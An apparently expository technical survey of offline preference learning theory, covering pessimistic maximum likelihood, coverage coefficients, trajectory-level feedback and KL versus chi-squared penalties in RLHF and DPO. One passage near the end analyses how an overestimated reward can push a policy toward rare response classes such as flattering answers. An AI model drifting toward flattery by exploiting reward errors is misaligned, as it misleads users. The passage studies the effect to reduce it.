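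Coverage here concerns features, not actions. In the counterexample, action 4 is never compared with another action, so a coefficient based on counts would be infinite. But the feature difference between actions 4 and 3 is the same as that between actions 1 and 2, and the data contain n − 1 comparisons of actions 1 and 2. With v = 0, the last factor is close to 1.

The method also succeeds there. When the set contains θ\*, actions 1 and 2 score at most their true rewards, −0.9 and −1, and action 3 scores 0 because its features are all zero. The learner therefore chooses action 3 or 4 and loses at most 0.1. It chooses action 4 once the penalty on θ₂ is small enough.

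Zhu and colleagues simulated this example with n from 10 to 500, repeating each sample size 100 times. As n grew, the MLE's error in the weighted measure shrank and the pessimistic policy's loss fell, but the greedy policy stayed poor. Even at n = 500, the estimate of θ₂ has a standard deviation of about 0.09, almost as large as θ₂ itself, so the data cannot yet reliably separate action 4 from action 3. Most of the pessimistic policy's advantage in this range must therefore come from avoiding actions 1 and 2.

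### The choice of reference vector

Zhu and colleagues introduce v because comparisons only determine differences in reward. In their example, two actions have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives no information about the weight on the first feature, so with v = 0 the last factor in the bound grows without limit as λ goes to zero. Setting v to the features of the second action removes the shared first feature, so the factor is at most 1.

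They remark that subtracting a constant vector v does not change the induced policy. This is true for the greedy learner, but the pessimistic learner's policy can change with v, because it takes a minimum over weight vectors and v affects which weight vector is worst.

They also suggest the most common feature vector in the data as a rule of thumb for v. In their counterexample this is the vector of action 2, which appears in every comparison. Action 2 then scores 0, and action 4 scores the smallest plausible value of θ₂ − θ₁, which depends on the single comparison of actions 2 and 3. Even a correct answer in that comparison does not rule out θ₁ = 1, because people would still give that answer 27% of the time if θ₁ were 1. With θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0.1, action 4 scores −0.9. The learner therefore chooses action 1 or 2 and loses at least 1 at every sample size, for any constant C large enough to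 make the set valid. The greedy learner makes this mistake only about 27% of the time.

This is consistent with the theorem, because with this v the last factor grows as √n and cancels the decrease in the error. It also shows that v acts as a baseline. Suppose v is the average feature vector of some policy π₀. Then π₀ scores 0, the learned policy scores at least 0, and each score is at most the policy's true advantage over π₀ whenever the set contains θ\*. The learned policy is therefore at least as good as π₀, with probability at least 1 − δ. With v = 0, the baseline is action 3, which happens to be nearly optimal. Taking v from a policy already known to be good is better than taking it from whatever occurs most often in the data. A related approach limits how far the learned policy departs from an existing language model.

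### How much of this loss is unavoidable

For Λ ≥ 2, consider all problems in which the last factor of the bound, with v = 0 and λ = 0, is at most Λ. Zhu and colleagues prove that for some choice of features no learner can guarantee a loss smaller than a constant times

Λ √(d/n)

on all of them, provided d exceeds 6 and n is at least a constant times dΛ².

The construction has d/3 equally likely situations with three actions each. In every situation, most comparisons are between the second and third actions, and a fraction 2/Λ² are between the first and third. The first action is slightly better or slightly worse than the second, and the learner has too few comparisons of the first action to tell which. This is the same argument as for the rare action with directly observed rewards.

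The lower bound matches the upper bound in Λ, d and n, apart from the confidence term. The lower bound does not contain γ, because all the rewards in its construction are close to zero. The claim that pessimistic MLE is optimal up to a constant factor therefore holds only when the reward range is treated as fixed.

### The exponential cost of a wide reward range

The constant γ is the smallest possible value of p(1 − p). It is small when one response is much better than the other, because people then almost always choose the better one, whatever the exact difference. They prefer it 99.3% of the time when the difference is 5 and 99.8% when it is 6, so a few dozen answers cannot distinguish the two. The last column of the table gives 1/(p(1 − p)), which is roughly the number of comparisons needed to estimate a difference with a standard deviation of 1.

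| Reward difference | Share preferring the better response | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 |
| 1 | 73% | 5 |
| 2 | 88% | 10 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 |

Zhu and colleagues state their lemma with 1/γ = 2 + exp(LB) + exp(−LB), but their proof has 2LB in place of LB. The proof is right, since two rewards between −LB and LB can differ by as much as 2LB. At LB = 5, 1/γ is about 150 in the stated version and about 22,000 in the correct one. The number of comparisons required for a given error is proportional to 1/γ², which rises from about 23,000 to 485 million with the correction. Latham and Moharrami (2026) use the larger exponent when they restate the lemma in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, which studies a learner that must also guarantee a minimum reward to a protected group.

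The factor 1/γ is partly due to the proof, which combines the smallest curvature that any pair could have with the largest noise that any answer could have. These do not occur together, because when an answer is nearly certain, both the curvature and the variance of the answer are small. Latham and Moharrami use this relation to reduce the leading factor from 1/γ to about (1 + B)/√γ, for features of length at most 1. The improvement applies only to large samples, because a second term proportional to 1/(γn) remains.

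At moderate B, the gain is smaller than the change from 1/γ to 1/√γ implies. At B = 5, that change alone would reduce the error bound by a factor of about 150. With the explicit constants of Latham and Moharrami, the leading term falls by a factor of 3.7, which corresponds to needing about one-fourteenth as many comparisons.

Some exponential factor is unavoidable when the data set is fixed. Suppose the rewards of responses A and B are higher than that of response C by 10 and 9, and people compare each of them with C 1,000 times but never with each other. In 84% of such data sets C never wins, so the answers don't show whether A or B is better. A learner that guesses will then choose B half of the time and lose 1 unit of reward. Twenty-five direct comparisons of A and B would identify the better one about 99% of the time.

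A learner that selects its own comparisons can choose informative ones. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) presents an exploration method and describes it as the first such algorithm without an exponential dependence on the reward scale. Earlier researchers had conjectured that this dependence might be unavoidable. The paper argues that the dependence is a real limitation of existing algorithms, not merely a result of loose analysis. It also notes that one response often clearly dominates another in language model applications, so large reward differences do arise in practice.

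*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) extends such results to general classes of reward functions. Its measure of a class's difficulty accounts for the curvature at each difference, which avoids the exponential constant. Its main theorem implies that learning from comparisons can be as statistically efficient as learning from observed rewards. This result also applies to learners that choose what to compare, and it offers no way to recover information missing from an existing data set.

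Poor coverage is a separate reason that a learner may need exponentially many samples. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes earlier proofs of this for learners whose initial policy almost never produces the best response.

### The contrast with ratings

The reward range also affects the argument of Ji and colleagues that comparisons are safer than ratings. They adapt the theorem on pessimistic MLE to finitely many situations and actions, with a separate reward for each pair. They conclude that the loss decreases as 1/√n under a mild coverage assumption, in contrast to their failure theorem for ratings. But their constant is

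1/γ = 2 + exp(R√(SA)) + exp(−R√(SA)),

which grows exponentially with the square root of the number of situation–action pairs. With one situation, 100 actions and R = 1, 1/γ is about 22,000, although no two true rewards differ by more than 1. With 10,000 actions it is about 10⁴³.

This growth is an artefact of the conversion. A vector of SA rewards, each of size at most R, can have length R√(SA), and the theorem uses this length as the bound B. The curvature depends only on the difference between two rewards, which is at most 2R for every reward function the algorithm considers. With 2R as the exponent, 1/γ is about 9.5 for R = 1, whatever the number of actions.

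The coverage assumption is harder to accept. Ji and colleagues say that it essentially requires the data to cover the actions of the best policy. Their coefficient takes the worst case over all reward errors that sum to zero, including errors that don't affect any comparison in the data. Suppose there is one situation and one poor action never appears in the comparisons. An error can then raise all the other rewards equally and lower the missing action's reward so that the errors still sum to zero. The reward differences between compared actions stay the same, but the best action's reward changes, so the coefficient is infinite. The assumption therefore requires a chain of comparisons linking every action to the best one, which is closer to full coverage than to single-policy coverage.

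When there are several situations, the coefficient is usually infinite even if people compare all actions. An error can raise every reward in one situation and lower every reward in another without affecting any comparison within a situation. This changes the best policy's average reward unless the situations are equally likely. It cannot change which action is best, so the definition could exclude such errors by requiring errors to sum to zero within each situation.

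The two theorems also differ in the problem sizes they cover. The failure theorem for ratings uses a bandit with n² actions. If A = n² in the theorem for comparisons, the bound grows with n even after the repair to γ, because it contains √(SA/n), so the theorem gives no guarantee on the kind of bandit where the rating-based algorithm fails. On a bandit of fixed size, the comparison bound goes to zero, but the rating-based algorithm converges as well. The two theorems therefore do not establish that ratings need better coverage than comparisons.

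### Rankings of more than two responses

Annotators often rank K responses at once. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices: the annotator picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, the probability of choosing a response is proportional to the exponential of its reward. If three responses have rewards 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them from highest to lowest reward is 0.67 × 0.73, or 0.49. With K = 2, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

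Zhu and colleagues compare two estimators. One maximises the probability of the whole ranking. The other splits the ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treats them as separate comparisons, as InstructGPT's training did. Both estimators converge, and adding pessimism to either gives a policy guarantee like the one for pairs. Splitting is less efficient in large samples because the pairs from one ranking are not independent. For example, if A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which trains simulated robots from rankings, also notes that splitting discards the joint structure of a ranking.

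The finite-sample bounds suggest the opposite order. The error bound for the full-ranking estimator contains a factor of K², which is 81 for nine responses, that the bound for the split estimator lacks. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a loose analysis, and their simulation supports that explanation. With K of 4 and 9, three random features and n from 10 to 500, the full-ranking estimator had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger at K = 9.

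The proofs of both bounds also mistakenly bound the squared length of a vector with nK(K − 1)/2 entries by a quantity that does not grow with n, which cannot hold for large samples. Both results can be restored by keeping the vector's projection onto d feature directions, as the proof for pairs does, because the vector matters only through that projection.

### Rewards that are not linear

When developers train the whole reward network, the reward is no longer linear in the unknown weights. Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to this case by adding a term for the curvature of the reward function. If α₂ bounds the reward function's second derivatives, the expression under the square root contains α₂B²/γ, which does not depend on n. With α₂ = 0.01, B = 1 and 1/γ = 150, this term is 1.5, so the bound stays above 1.2 times C for any amount of data. They leave open how to obtain a bound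 that shrinks to zero as n grows.

Part of the difficulty comes from measuring error in terms of the weights. Swapping two hidden units of a neural network, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the reward, so two networks can assign the same reward to every response even when their weights are far apart. A bound on predicted reward differences avoids this problem and can shrink to zero.

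Suppose the true reward function is one of N candidates. A wrong candidate can have a likelihood at least as high as the true function's only if the observed answers favour it by chance. The probability of this falls exponentially with the total squared Hellinger distance between the answer probabilities that the two functions predict. (Hellinger distance measures how easily two distributions can be told apart.) With probability at least 1 − δ, the candidate with the highest likelihood is therefore within a total squared distance of log(N/δ) of the truth. Converting probabilities back into rewards gives a mean squared error in the reward differences of at most 2 log(N/δ)/(γ²n). The argument needs no assumption about the shape of the reward function.

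*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives a bound of this type for a learner that collects comparisons over T rounds. With N candidates, the sum of squared errors over the observed pairs never exceeds 2e log(NT/δ), with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million candidates, 10,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the root mean squared error is at most 0.12. The constant is presumably small because the rewards have a narrow range.

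These results still average over the observed pairs, so a function that fits them well may be badly wrong about a rare kind of response. The true reward function must also be among the candidates. Latham and Moharrami stress that fitting a linear layer to a network does not show that it is, and that the error from a misspecified reward need not shrink with more comparisons. They also note that the confidence bound does not automatically apply to reward networks trained as a whole. For such networks, Zhu and colleagues suggest heuristic forms of pessimism in place of their algorithm. The theorem for linear rewards then motivates the penalty but does not guarantee that it is large enough.

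## Comparisons of whole trajectories

When a person compares two recordings of a robot clearing a table, they give one answer for all the movements in both recordings. The learner has to infer which movements led to the preference. It may also have to learn from the recordings how movements change the situation, because the best policy can combine movements that never occur together in the data.

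A trajectory τ has H steps, each with a situation and an action, and its true total reward lies between 0 and R. The value J(π) of a policy π is the average total reward of the trajectories it produces. The Bradley–Terry model now applies to the difference in total reward between two trajectories.

### Pessimism over general rewards

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that rewards are linear. Its learner starts from a class of candidate reward functions, which may be neural networks and may reward a trajectory as a whole rather than step by step.

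1. It finds the candidate under which the observed answers are most probable.
2. It keeps every candidate whose log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of the highest.
3. It scores each policy by its average reward minus that of a reference distribution of trajectories, using whichever remaining candidate makes this difference smallest. It then picks the policy with the highest score.

The reference does the same job as the vector v in the linear case.

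The theorem assumes that the class contains the true reward, that all candidates lie between 0 and R, and that the learner knows the link function and the effects of actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy π̂ then satisfies, for any target policy π,

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ c (C_r/γ) √( log(N/δ) / n ).

Here c is a universal constant, γ is the link function's smallest slope between −R and R, and N measures the size of the class. For linear rewards with d features, log N is about d log n.

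Let e(τ) be a candidate's error on trajectory τ. For each candidate, take the average of e(τ) − e(τ′), with τ from the target policy and τ′ from the reference, and divide it by the root mean square of the same difference over the compared pairs. The coverage coefficient C_r is the largest such ratio over all candidates, or 0 if none is positive.

Zhan and colleagues recommend using the distribution of one of the two trajectories in each pair in the data as the reference. As with the baseline π₀ in the linear case, the learned policy is then very probably at least as good as the policy that produced those trajectories. C_r is also at most √C_traj, where the trajectory coefficient C_traj is the largest ratio of a trajectory's probability under the target policy to its probability in the data.

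For linear rewards, the theorem recovers the bound of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithmic factors. The exponent in the reward range is at most half as large, because two rewards between 0 and R differ by at most R. Finding the best worst case is computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues describe a practical version that moves the likelihood into the objective and uses gradient steps, but the theorem does not directly cover it.

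### Unknown transitions

For language models, it is natural to assume that the effects of actions are known, because each new token is added to the text. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this assumption in a method for training models to reason. For a robot, the learner usually has to estimate the transitions, meaning the probabilities of the next situation given the current situation and action.

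Zhan and colleagues estimate these probabilities by maximum likelihood too, and keep every transition model that fits nearly as well as the best one. The learner then takes the worst case over rewards and transitions together. If the true transitions are among the candidates, the bound on the loss gains one term:

c H R C_P √( log(H N_P/δ) / n ).

N_P measures the size of the transition class. C_P compares the average error in next-situation probabilities along the target policy's path with the root mean squared error in the data. An error at any of the H steps can change everything that follows, lowering the total reward by up to R. With R = 1 and H = 20, an average absolute error of 0.01 per step could therefore lower the total reward by up to 0.2.

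The transition term requires coverage only of separate steps, even if people reward trajectories as a whole, whereas the reward term may require coverage of whole trajectories. Estimating transitions also requires no human judgement, so the learner can reduce this part of the loss with recordings that nobody has compared.

### Twenty steps and a million trajectories

Suppose a task has 20 steps with two possible actions at each, and only the step number changes between steps. The data-collecting policy chooses each action by a fair coin flip, so each has probability 1/2 and the step coefficient C_step (the concentrability coefficient of the target policy, taken step by step) is 2. But any particular sequence of 20 actions has probability 1 in 1,048,576, so C_traj is about a million.

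Zhan and colleagues state that a step coefficient of C can occur with a trajectory coefficient of Cᴴ. Independent choices, as in this example, give exactly Cᴴ. In the construction Zhan and colleagues use in their proof, however, the trajectory coefficient is infinite because the target trajectory never occurs in the data.

Whether the large coefficient matters depends on the reward. First suppose that one secret sequence has reward 1 and all others have reward 0. The secret sequence has a 1.9% chance of appearing in 10,000 comparisons, which contain 20,000 trajectories. If it doesn't appear, every answer is a coin flip. Any learner loses more than 0.98 on average over the possible secret sequences.

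Now suppose that each action matching the secret sequence adds 0.05 to the reward, so the best trajectory still has reward 1. That trajectory is as rare as before, but the learner can now learn it one step at a time. At each step, the two trajectories have different actions in about 5,000 of the comparisons, and people prefer the one with the matching action 51.2% of the time. If the learner picks whichever action wins more often, it chooses wrongly at about 4% of steps, so it loses about 0.04.

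### Errors that cancel

Zhan and colleagues prove that step coverage is not always enough, even when rewards add up over steps. For any C > 1 and at least two steps, they construct problems with additive rewards and C_step at most C on which every learner can lose at least a constant times the smaller of C − 1 and 1, however much data it has.

For C = 2, the hard case has a single state, and only the last two actions affect the reward. The data contain two kinds of trajectory in equal shares. Under one possible reward function, action A earns 1 and action B earns 0 at each of the last two steps, and under the other these rewards are swapped.

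| Last two actions | Share of the data | Reward if A earns 1 | Reward if B earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| A, B | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| B, A | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| B, B | 0% | 0 | 2 |

Each action appears half of the time at each step. But every trajectory in the data has reward 1 under both reward functions, so each answer is equally likely to favour either trajectory. A policy's losses under the two functions always add up to 2, so every learner loses at least 1 under one of them.

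Zhan and colleagues conclude that the guarantee must depend on the trajectory coefficient. They support this with another lower bound, of order √((C − 1)/n) for large n, over problems with C_traj at most C. However, in the construction for C ≥ 2, the rare trajectory repeats one action that has probability 1/C at every step. The step coefficient is therefore just as large, so this bound does not show which of the two coefficients matters.

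Additive rewards alone do not remove the dependence on the trajectory coefficient. Suppose the table is changed so that (A, A) and (B, B) each make up 0.1% of the data, and the other two sequences share the rest equally. C_step is still 2, but C_traj is 1,000. With 100 comparisons, there is a 67% chance that neither rare sequence appears, in which case the learner has no information about which action earns the reward.

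### A guarantee that needs only step coverage

In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) nevertheless prove a guarantee that depends on the step coefficient of the best policy. In their model, each step has a reward between 0 and 1, and people compare trajectories by the sum of these rewards. The learner does not know the transitions.

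In each round, the algorithm searches for a reward function and a value function (an estimate of future reward) that make the current policy look as bad as possible compared with the data. It penalises pairs that fit the comparisons poorly or whose two functions contradict each other. It then shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimated values. After K rounds, it picks one of the K policies at random and follows it for a whole trajectory.

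If the reward class contains the truth, the value functions can represent all the quantities that the algorithm computes, and K is at least n, then the loss is at most of order

H² √( C_step / n ),

up to logarithms and factors that depend on the comparison model.

The difference from the lower bound of Zhan and colleagues comes from how the data arise, not from the additive reward, which the hard case in the table also has. Ren and Xie assume that both trajectories in each pair come independently from one Markov policy, which chooses each action based only on the current situation. No such policy can produce the data in the table. With one situation and even odds at both steps, it would produce all four sequences equally often. Comparisons between A, A and B, B would then reveal the answer quickly, because people would prefer the better one 88% of the time.

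### Why errors cannot hide in Markov data

The inequality behind this result comes from *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025). It bounds a candidate reward's error under a new policy by its error on trajectories in the data, using only the step coefficient. The original bound has a factor of H³, which Yuan and colleagues improved to H. The improved bound follows from a short argument about variances.

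Let e(τ) again be a candidate's error, which is now the sum of its errors at each step. Define the contribution of step h as the change in the expected total error when the action at step h becomes known, assuming the data-collecting policy chooses all later actions. If that policy depends only on the current state, the contribution has mean zero whatever happened earlier. Contributions from different steps are then uncorrelated, so the variance of e(τ) in the data is at least the sum of the contributions' mean squares.

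The target policy's average error minus the average error in the data equals the sum of the H average contributions along the target's path. Moving from the data to this path multiplies each mean square by at most C_step. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

(average error under the target − average error in the data)² ≤ H C_step × variance of e(τ) in the data.

In the table, the second action depends on the first, so errors at the two steps always have opposite signs and cancel.

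The inequality also improves Zhan and colleagues' theorem without changing their algorithm. When both trajectories in a pair come from the same Markov policy, the mean squared difference between their errors is twice the variance of e(τ). If every candidate reward is additive, C_r² is therefore at most H C_step/2. In the 20-step example this bound is 20, whereas the trajectory coefficient gives about a million. The two papers' results are therefore consistent once the structure of the data and the reward is taken into account.

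Both conditions are necessary. Learning fails in the secret-sequence example, where the data are Markov but the reward is all-or-nothing. Ren and Xie prove a general version of this result for tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds. Even when the learner sees each trajectory's outcome directly, C_step is at most 2, and transitions are deterministic, the learner needs a number of trajectories proportional to 2ᴴ to get its expected loss below 1/8.

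The Markov condition is easy to violate in practice. If one robot always plays A then B and another always plays B then A, each follows a Markov policy, but their pooled recordings are the data in the table. Pooling does little harm if one policy in the pool covers the target well by itself. Suppose that policy supplies a share w of the trajectories, the pairs are random, and the learner uses that policy's trajectories as the reference. The variance in the pool is at least w times the variance within those trajectories, so the bound on C_r² grows by at most a factor of 1/w.

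The learner could also make any data Markov by including the whole history in the situation. But in the table, the situation "after A" would then never occur with action A, and the step coefficient would be infinite. This problem is built into language models, because the situation before each token is the entire text so far. Jia and colleagues note that the step coefficient then essentially reduces to the trajectory coefficient. Step coverage helps mainly in tasks such as robot control, where different routes can lead to the same situation.

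### The price of one judgement per trajectory

Ren and Xie also quantify the disadvantage of giving the learner one number per trajectory instead of a reward at every step. This number lies between 0 and H and equals the total reward on average. With this feedback, their algorithm needs on the order of H⁴C_step/ε² trajectories for a loss of ε. They prove that some problems with deterministic transitions and a coefficient of at most 2 require on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories. Because this lower bound covers only coefficients up to 2, it cannot establish how the required number of trajectories grows with C_step, although they describe the two results as matching in the coefficient as well.

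A sequence of H steps, each with two equally common actions, illustrates the rate. A label between 0 and H can have noise of order H, as when an annotator gives either 0 or H. With n labels, the learner can estimate the advantage of one action over the other to within about H/√n. Choosing wrongly at many of the H steps therefore lowers the total reward by about H²/√n.

With step-by-step rewards, the known lower bound for general problems is of order H³/ε². Ren and Xie attribute the extra factor of H entirely to compressing many rewards into one number. The size of the noise also matters, because if the label were the sum of H independently noisy step rewards, its noise would be of order √H, and the same calculation would give a loss of H^(3/2)/√n. H³/ε² trajectories would then be enough on this sequence of steps.

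Bounds for comparisons contain factors that depend on the comparison model. Ren and Xie treat this model as fixed, but the total reward can be as large as H. If people's sensitivity to each unit of reward doesn't depend on the length of the task, the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve at a reward difference of H shrinks exponentially with H, and is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at H = 20. Jia and colleagues make this effect explicit in their bound for comparisons, which contains exp(2R). The 20-step example avoided it only because its total reward never exceeded 1.

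Some outcomes that are not sums can still be learned. Ren and Xie prove a bound for a class of such outcomes. The bound includes a coefficient that compares squared differences in step rewards with squared differences in outcomes. This coefficient is at least 10 million for the secret-sequence example. For plain sums it is infinite unless the reward class is restricted, because moving 0.1 of reward from one step to another leaves every total unchanged. Their theorem for sums avoids this problem because it does not require the learner to recover each step's reward.

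### People who look ahead

Zhan and colleagues also consider raters who compare single actions, judging each by the total reward that would follow if the best policy took over afterwards. The difference between two actions is then often small even when total rewards are large, because a good policy can recover from one mistake. The exponential factor depends on how large this difference can be.

Their learner picks the action with the highest estimate, without a penalty. The data must cover the situations the best policy visits, and the bound they use to check coverage requires the comparisons there to include every action. Near-ties between the best action and the other actions must also be rare. If the best action always leads by a fixed gap, the loss falls as 1/n, because a mistake requires an error of at least half the gap in one of two estimates, and the mean squared error falls as 1/n.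 The printed bound contains a factor that goes to zero in this case, which cannot be right for finite n, but the argument above still gives the 1/n rate.

Real raters may not know how the best policy would continue. Jia and colleagues partly remedy this by proving that advantages under any policy can serve as step rewards. An action's advantage under a policy is its long-term value if that policy continues afterwards, minus the policy's average value in the same situation. The result holds because a new policy's total advantage equals its improvement over the policy used to calculate the advantages. The learner must then plan over all the steps, since choosing the highest advantage at each step may not give the best policy.

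A dynamic choice model, an idea from econometrics, applies when the data record what people did themselves. The person chooses action a in situation s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + the average of V(s′) over the next situation s′, and V(s) = the log of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over actions.

V is the value the person expects from later choices, so the observed choices reflect more than immediate reward. Suppose studying has reward −1 and leads to a situation with V = 5, while going out has reward 1 and leads to V = 2. The values of Q are 4 and 3, so the person studies 73% of the time. A learner that ignores V would infer that studying has the higher immediate reward.

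Li, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Learning Dynamic Choices via Pessimism*, analyse an offline learner for such data. The learner estimates the choice probabilities and Q by maximum likelihood, recovers the reward from the equation for Q, then plans with a penalty for uncertainty. Its guarantee requires single-policy coverage, and depends on coverage and the number of features in nearly the same way as the guarantee for a learner that observes rewards directly.

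To recover the reward, the learner must subtract the average of V(s′) from Q, which requires knowing the transitions. An error in the transitions therefore causes an error in the reward, although the two may partly cancel in planning. Choices also don't determine the level of Q in each situation. Dynamic choice models usually fix this level by assuming that one action has a known reward, such as 0. If that reward is 0, V at the last step is minus the natural logarithm of how often the person takes that action. A frequency of 13.5% gives V = 2, and 0.7% gives V = 5.

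The second figure is much harder to estimate because the reference action appears only about seven times in 1,000 choices. The estimate of V therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.4, compared with 0.08 when V = 2.

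## Language models penalised for leaving a reference model

The penalised learners described so far compute an allowance for uncertainty from the data. Developers of language models usually subtract a simpler penalty, which uses no record counts or error estimates and grows as the trained model departs from the reference policy (the model before preference training). This penalty protects the learner when errors in the estimated reward are small compared with the penalty's strength, but one large error on a rare kind of response can overwhelm it.

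### The KL objective and direct preference optimisation

If π_ref is the reference policy, the usual objective is

J_β(π) = average reward of π − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) over prompts s and over responses a from π. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises J_β is

π_β(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp(r(s, a)/β) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see this, substitute the formula into the objective. For a single prompt, J_β(π) equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_β), which is largest when π = π_β. With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies a response's odds by 2.7, and an advantage of 1 multiplies them by about 22,000.

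In practice the learner puts an estimated reward r̂ into this formula, and reinforcement learning approximates the solution. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023 to avoid both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They solved the formula for the reward:

r(s, a) = β log( π_β(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) + β log Z(s).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two responses' rewards. Each policy therefore implies a reward difference between any two responses to the same prompt. DPO picks the policy whose implied differences make the observed preferences most probable under the Bradley–Terry model.

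Suppose training doubles the probability of one response and halves that of another. With β = 0.1, the implied reward difference is 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, so the model predicts that people prefer the first response 53% of the time. If people actually prefer it 73% of the time, the true difference is 1, and the ratio of the two probabilities must change by a factor of about 22,000. Ordinary preferences can therefore move a DPO model far from its reference.

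Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that if DPO searches exactly the policies that the formula produces from some class of reward functions, it returns the same policy as fitting a reward from that class by maximum likelihood and then solving the KL problem. Any weakness of the KL penalty then affects both methods.

### A rare response with an overestimated reward

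Suppose all responses to a prompt are equally good, and the reward estimates are correct except for one response, whose reward is overestimated by 1 and whose reference probability is 0.0001. With β = 0.1, that response has a weight of 0.0001 × e^(1/0.1) ≈ 2.2 in the formula, while all the others together have a weight of 0.9999, so it receives about 69% of the probability.

The example is best read as describing a class of responses, such as answers that flatter the user, because reward models tend to make the same mistake on similar responses. A single long response usually has a probability far below 0.0001 under the reference model.

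The penalty fails here because it grows only with the logarithm of a response's rarity, while the uncertainty about the response grows with the square root. The penalty for moving all the probability to this response is 0.1 × log(10,000), or 0.92, which is less than the overestimate of 1. With n records from the reference policy, the error in the average rating of a response with probability p is of order 1/√(np). If the response were 100 times rarer, this error would be ten times as large, but the penalty would rise by only 0.46.

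Huang and colleagues propose a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence,

D(π) = ½ × average over a ~ π_ref of ( π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) − 1 )².

The best policy under this penalty multiplies each reference probability by 1 + (r̂(s, a) − m)/β, where m is the average of r̂ under the reference policy, as long as no factor is negative. The factor grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. In the example, the overestimated response has a factor of 11 and gets 0.11% of the probability. A policy that always chose this response would incur a penalty of about 500.

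A drawback of the chi-squared penalty is that the rare response would still get only 0.11% even if it really were better by 1, because the formula gives the same result whether the estimate is right or wrong. A learner with more data can safely use a smaller β.

### How much overestimation each penalty covers

Both penalties obey an inequality that shows how far they work as uncertainty penalties. Let e be the error r̂ − r, shifted so that its average under the reference policy is zero, and let V be its mean square under that policy. Two standard inequalities, Cauchy–Schwarz and the one between geometric and arithmetic means, give for every policy π

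average of e under π ≤ √(2 D(π) V) ≤ β D(π) + V/(2β).

The estimated reward minus the chi-squared penalty therefore exceeds the true reward by at most V/(2β), whichever policy the optimiser finds. V is also the quantity that a learner can make small by fitting data from the reference policy. The corresponding bound for KL, due to Donsker and Varadhan, is

average of e under π ≤ β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β log( average of exp(e/β) under π_ref ).

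The last term in each bound is the overestimation that the penalty does not offset. In the example, V is about 0.0001, so this term is at most 0.0005 for the chi-squared penalty. For the KL penalty it is 0.116, and the KL solution reaches this limit, since its reward is overestimated by 0.69 and its penalty is only 0.57. The two terms are nearly equal when all errors are much smaller than β. They differ when errors are large, because the KL bound depends on the exponential of the error and the chi-squared bound only on its square.

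Combining the chi-squared bound with the decomposition from the first section gives a guarantee. Against any target policy π, the learned policy loses at most V/β + 2β D(π). With the best choice of β this is

2 √( (C − 1) V ), where C = 1 + 2D(π).

C is the average of π/π_ref over the target policy's responses, so it is at most the largest value of that ratio. When the data come from π_ref, this largest value is the concentrability coefficient. Since V is of order 1/n, the loss is of order 1/√n under single-policy coverage.

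Huang and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for a variant of DPO. The variant replaces log(π/π_ref) in DPO's objective with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref), which adds a KL penalty to the chi-squared one. The logarithm is needed because a pure chi-squared penalty can give a response probability zero, and the policy then no longer determines that response's reward. If the learner chooses among N policies and true rewards lie between 0 and R, its loss against a target with coefficient C is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

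M e^(2R) √( C log(N/δ) / n ),

where M bounds the reward differences that the policies imply. The policies must include the best one for the combined penalty, and β must suit C. If C is unknown, setting β proportional to 1/√n gives a bound with C in place of √C. The factor e^(2R) is the cost of a wide reward range under Bradley–Terry that also appears with linear rewards. The reference policy has C = 1, so the learned policy cannot be much worse than the model it started from.

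The guarantee is more restrictive for a language model than it looks, because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. With R = 1 and β = 0.01, the best policy under the combined penalty can make a response at most about 100 times more likely. Making each of 200 tokens 5% more likely would make the response about 17,000 times more likely.

### No good β for every problem

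To show that the KL penalty does worse, Huang and colleagues use one prompt with four responses.

- Response A has reference probability ½ and reward ½.
- Response B has almost all of the other half and reward 0.
- Responses X and Y have reference probability 1/(2n) each. X has reward 1 and Y has reward 0, but the learner knows only that one of them has reward 1.

People make n comparisons between responses from the reference policy. There is about a 13.5% chance that neither X nor Y appears in any of them. In that case, the data fit both possibilities equally well, and the estimate may give the high reward to Y. Even a comparison of X with A would favour the wrong possibility 38% of the time. No learner can reliably find X, but a cautious one can choose A, which the data cover well. The table gives the loss compared with always choosing A when n = 10,000 and the estimate favours Y.

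| β | Share of Y, KL | Loss, KL | Share of Y, chi-squared | Loss, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.07% | 0.060 | 0.02% | 0.0001 |
| 0.10 | 1.5% | 0.011 | 0.03% | 0.0002 |
| 0.05 | 69% | 0.344 | 0.06% | 0.0003 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.500 | 0.13% | 0.0007 |
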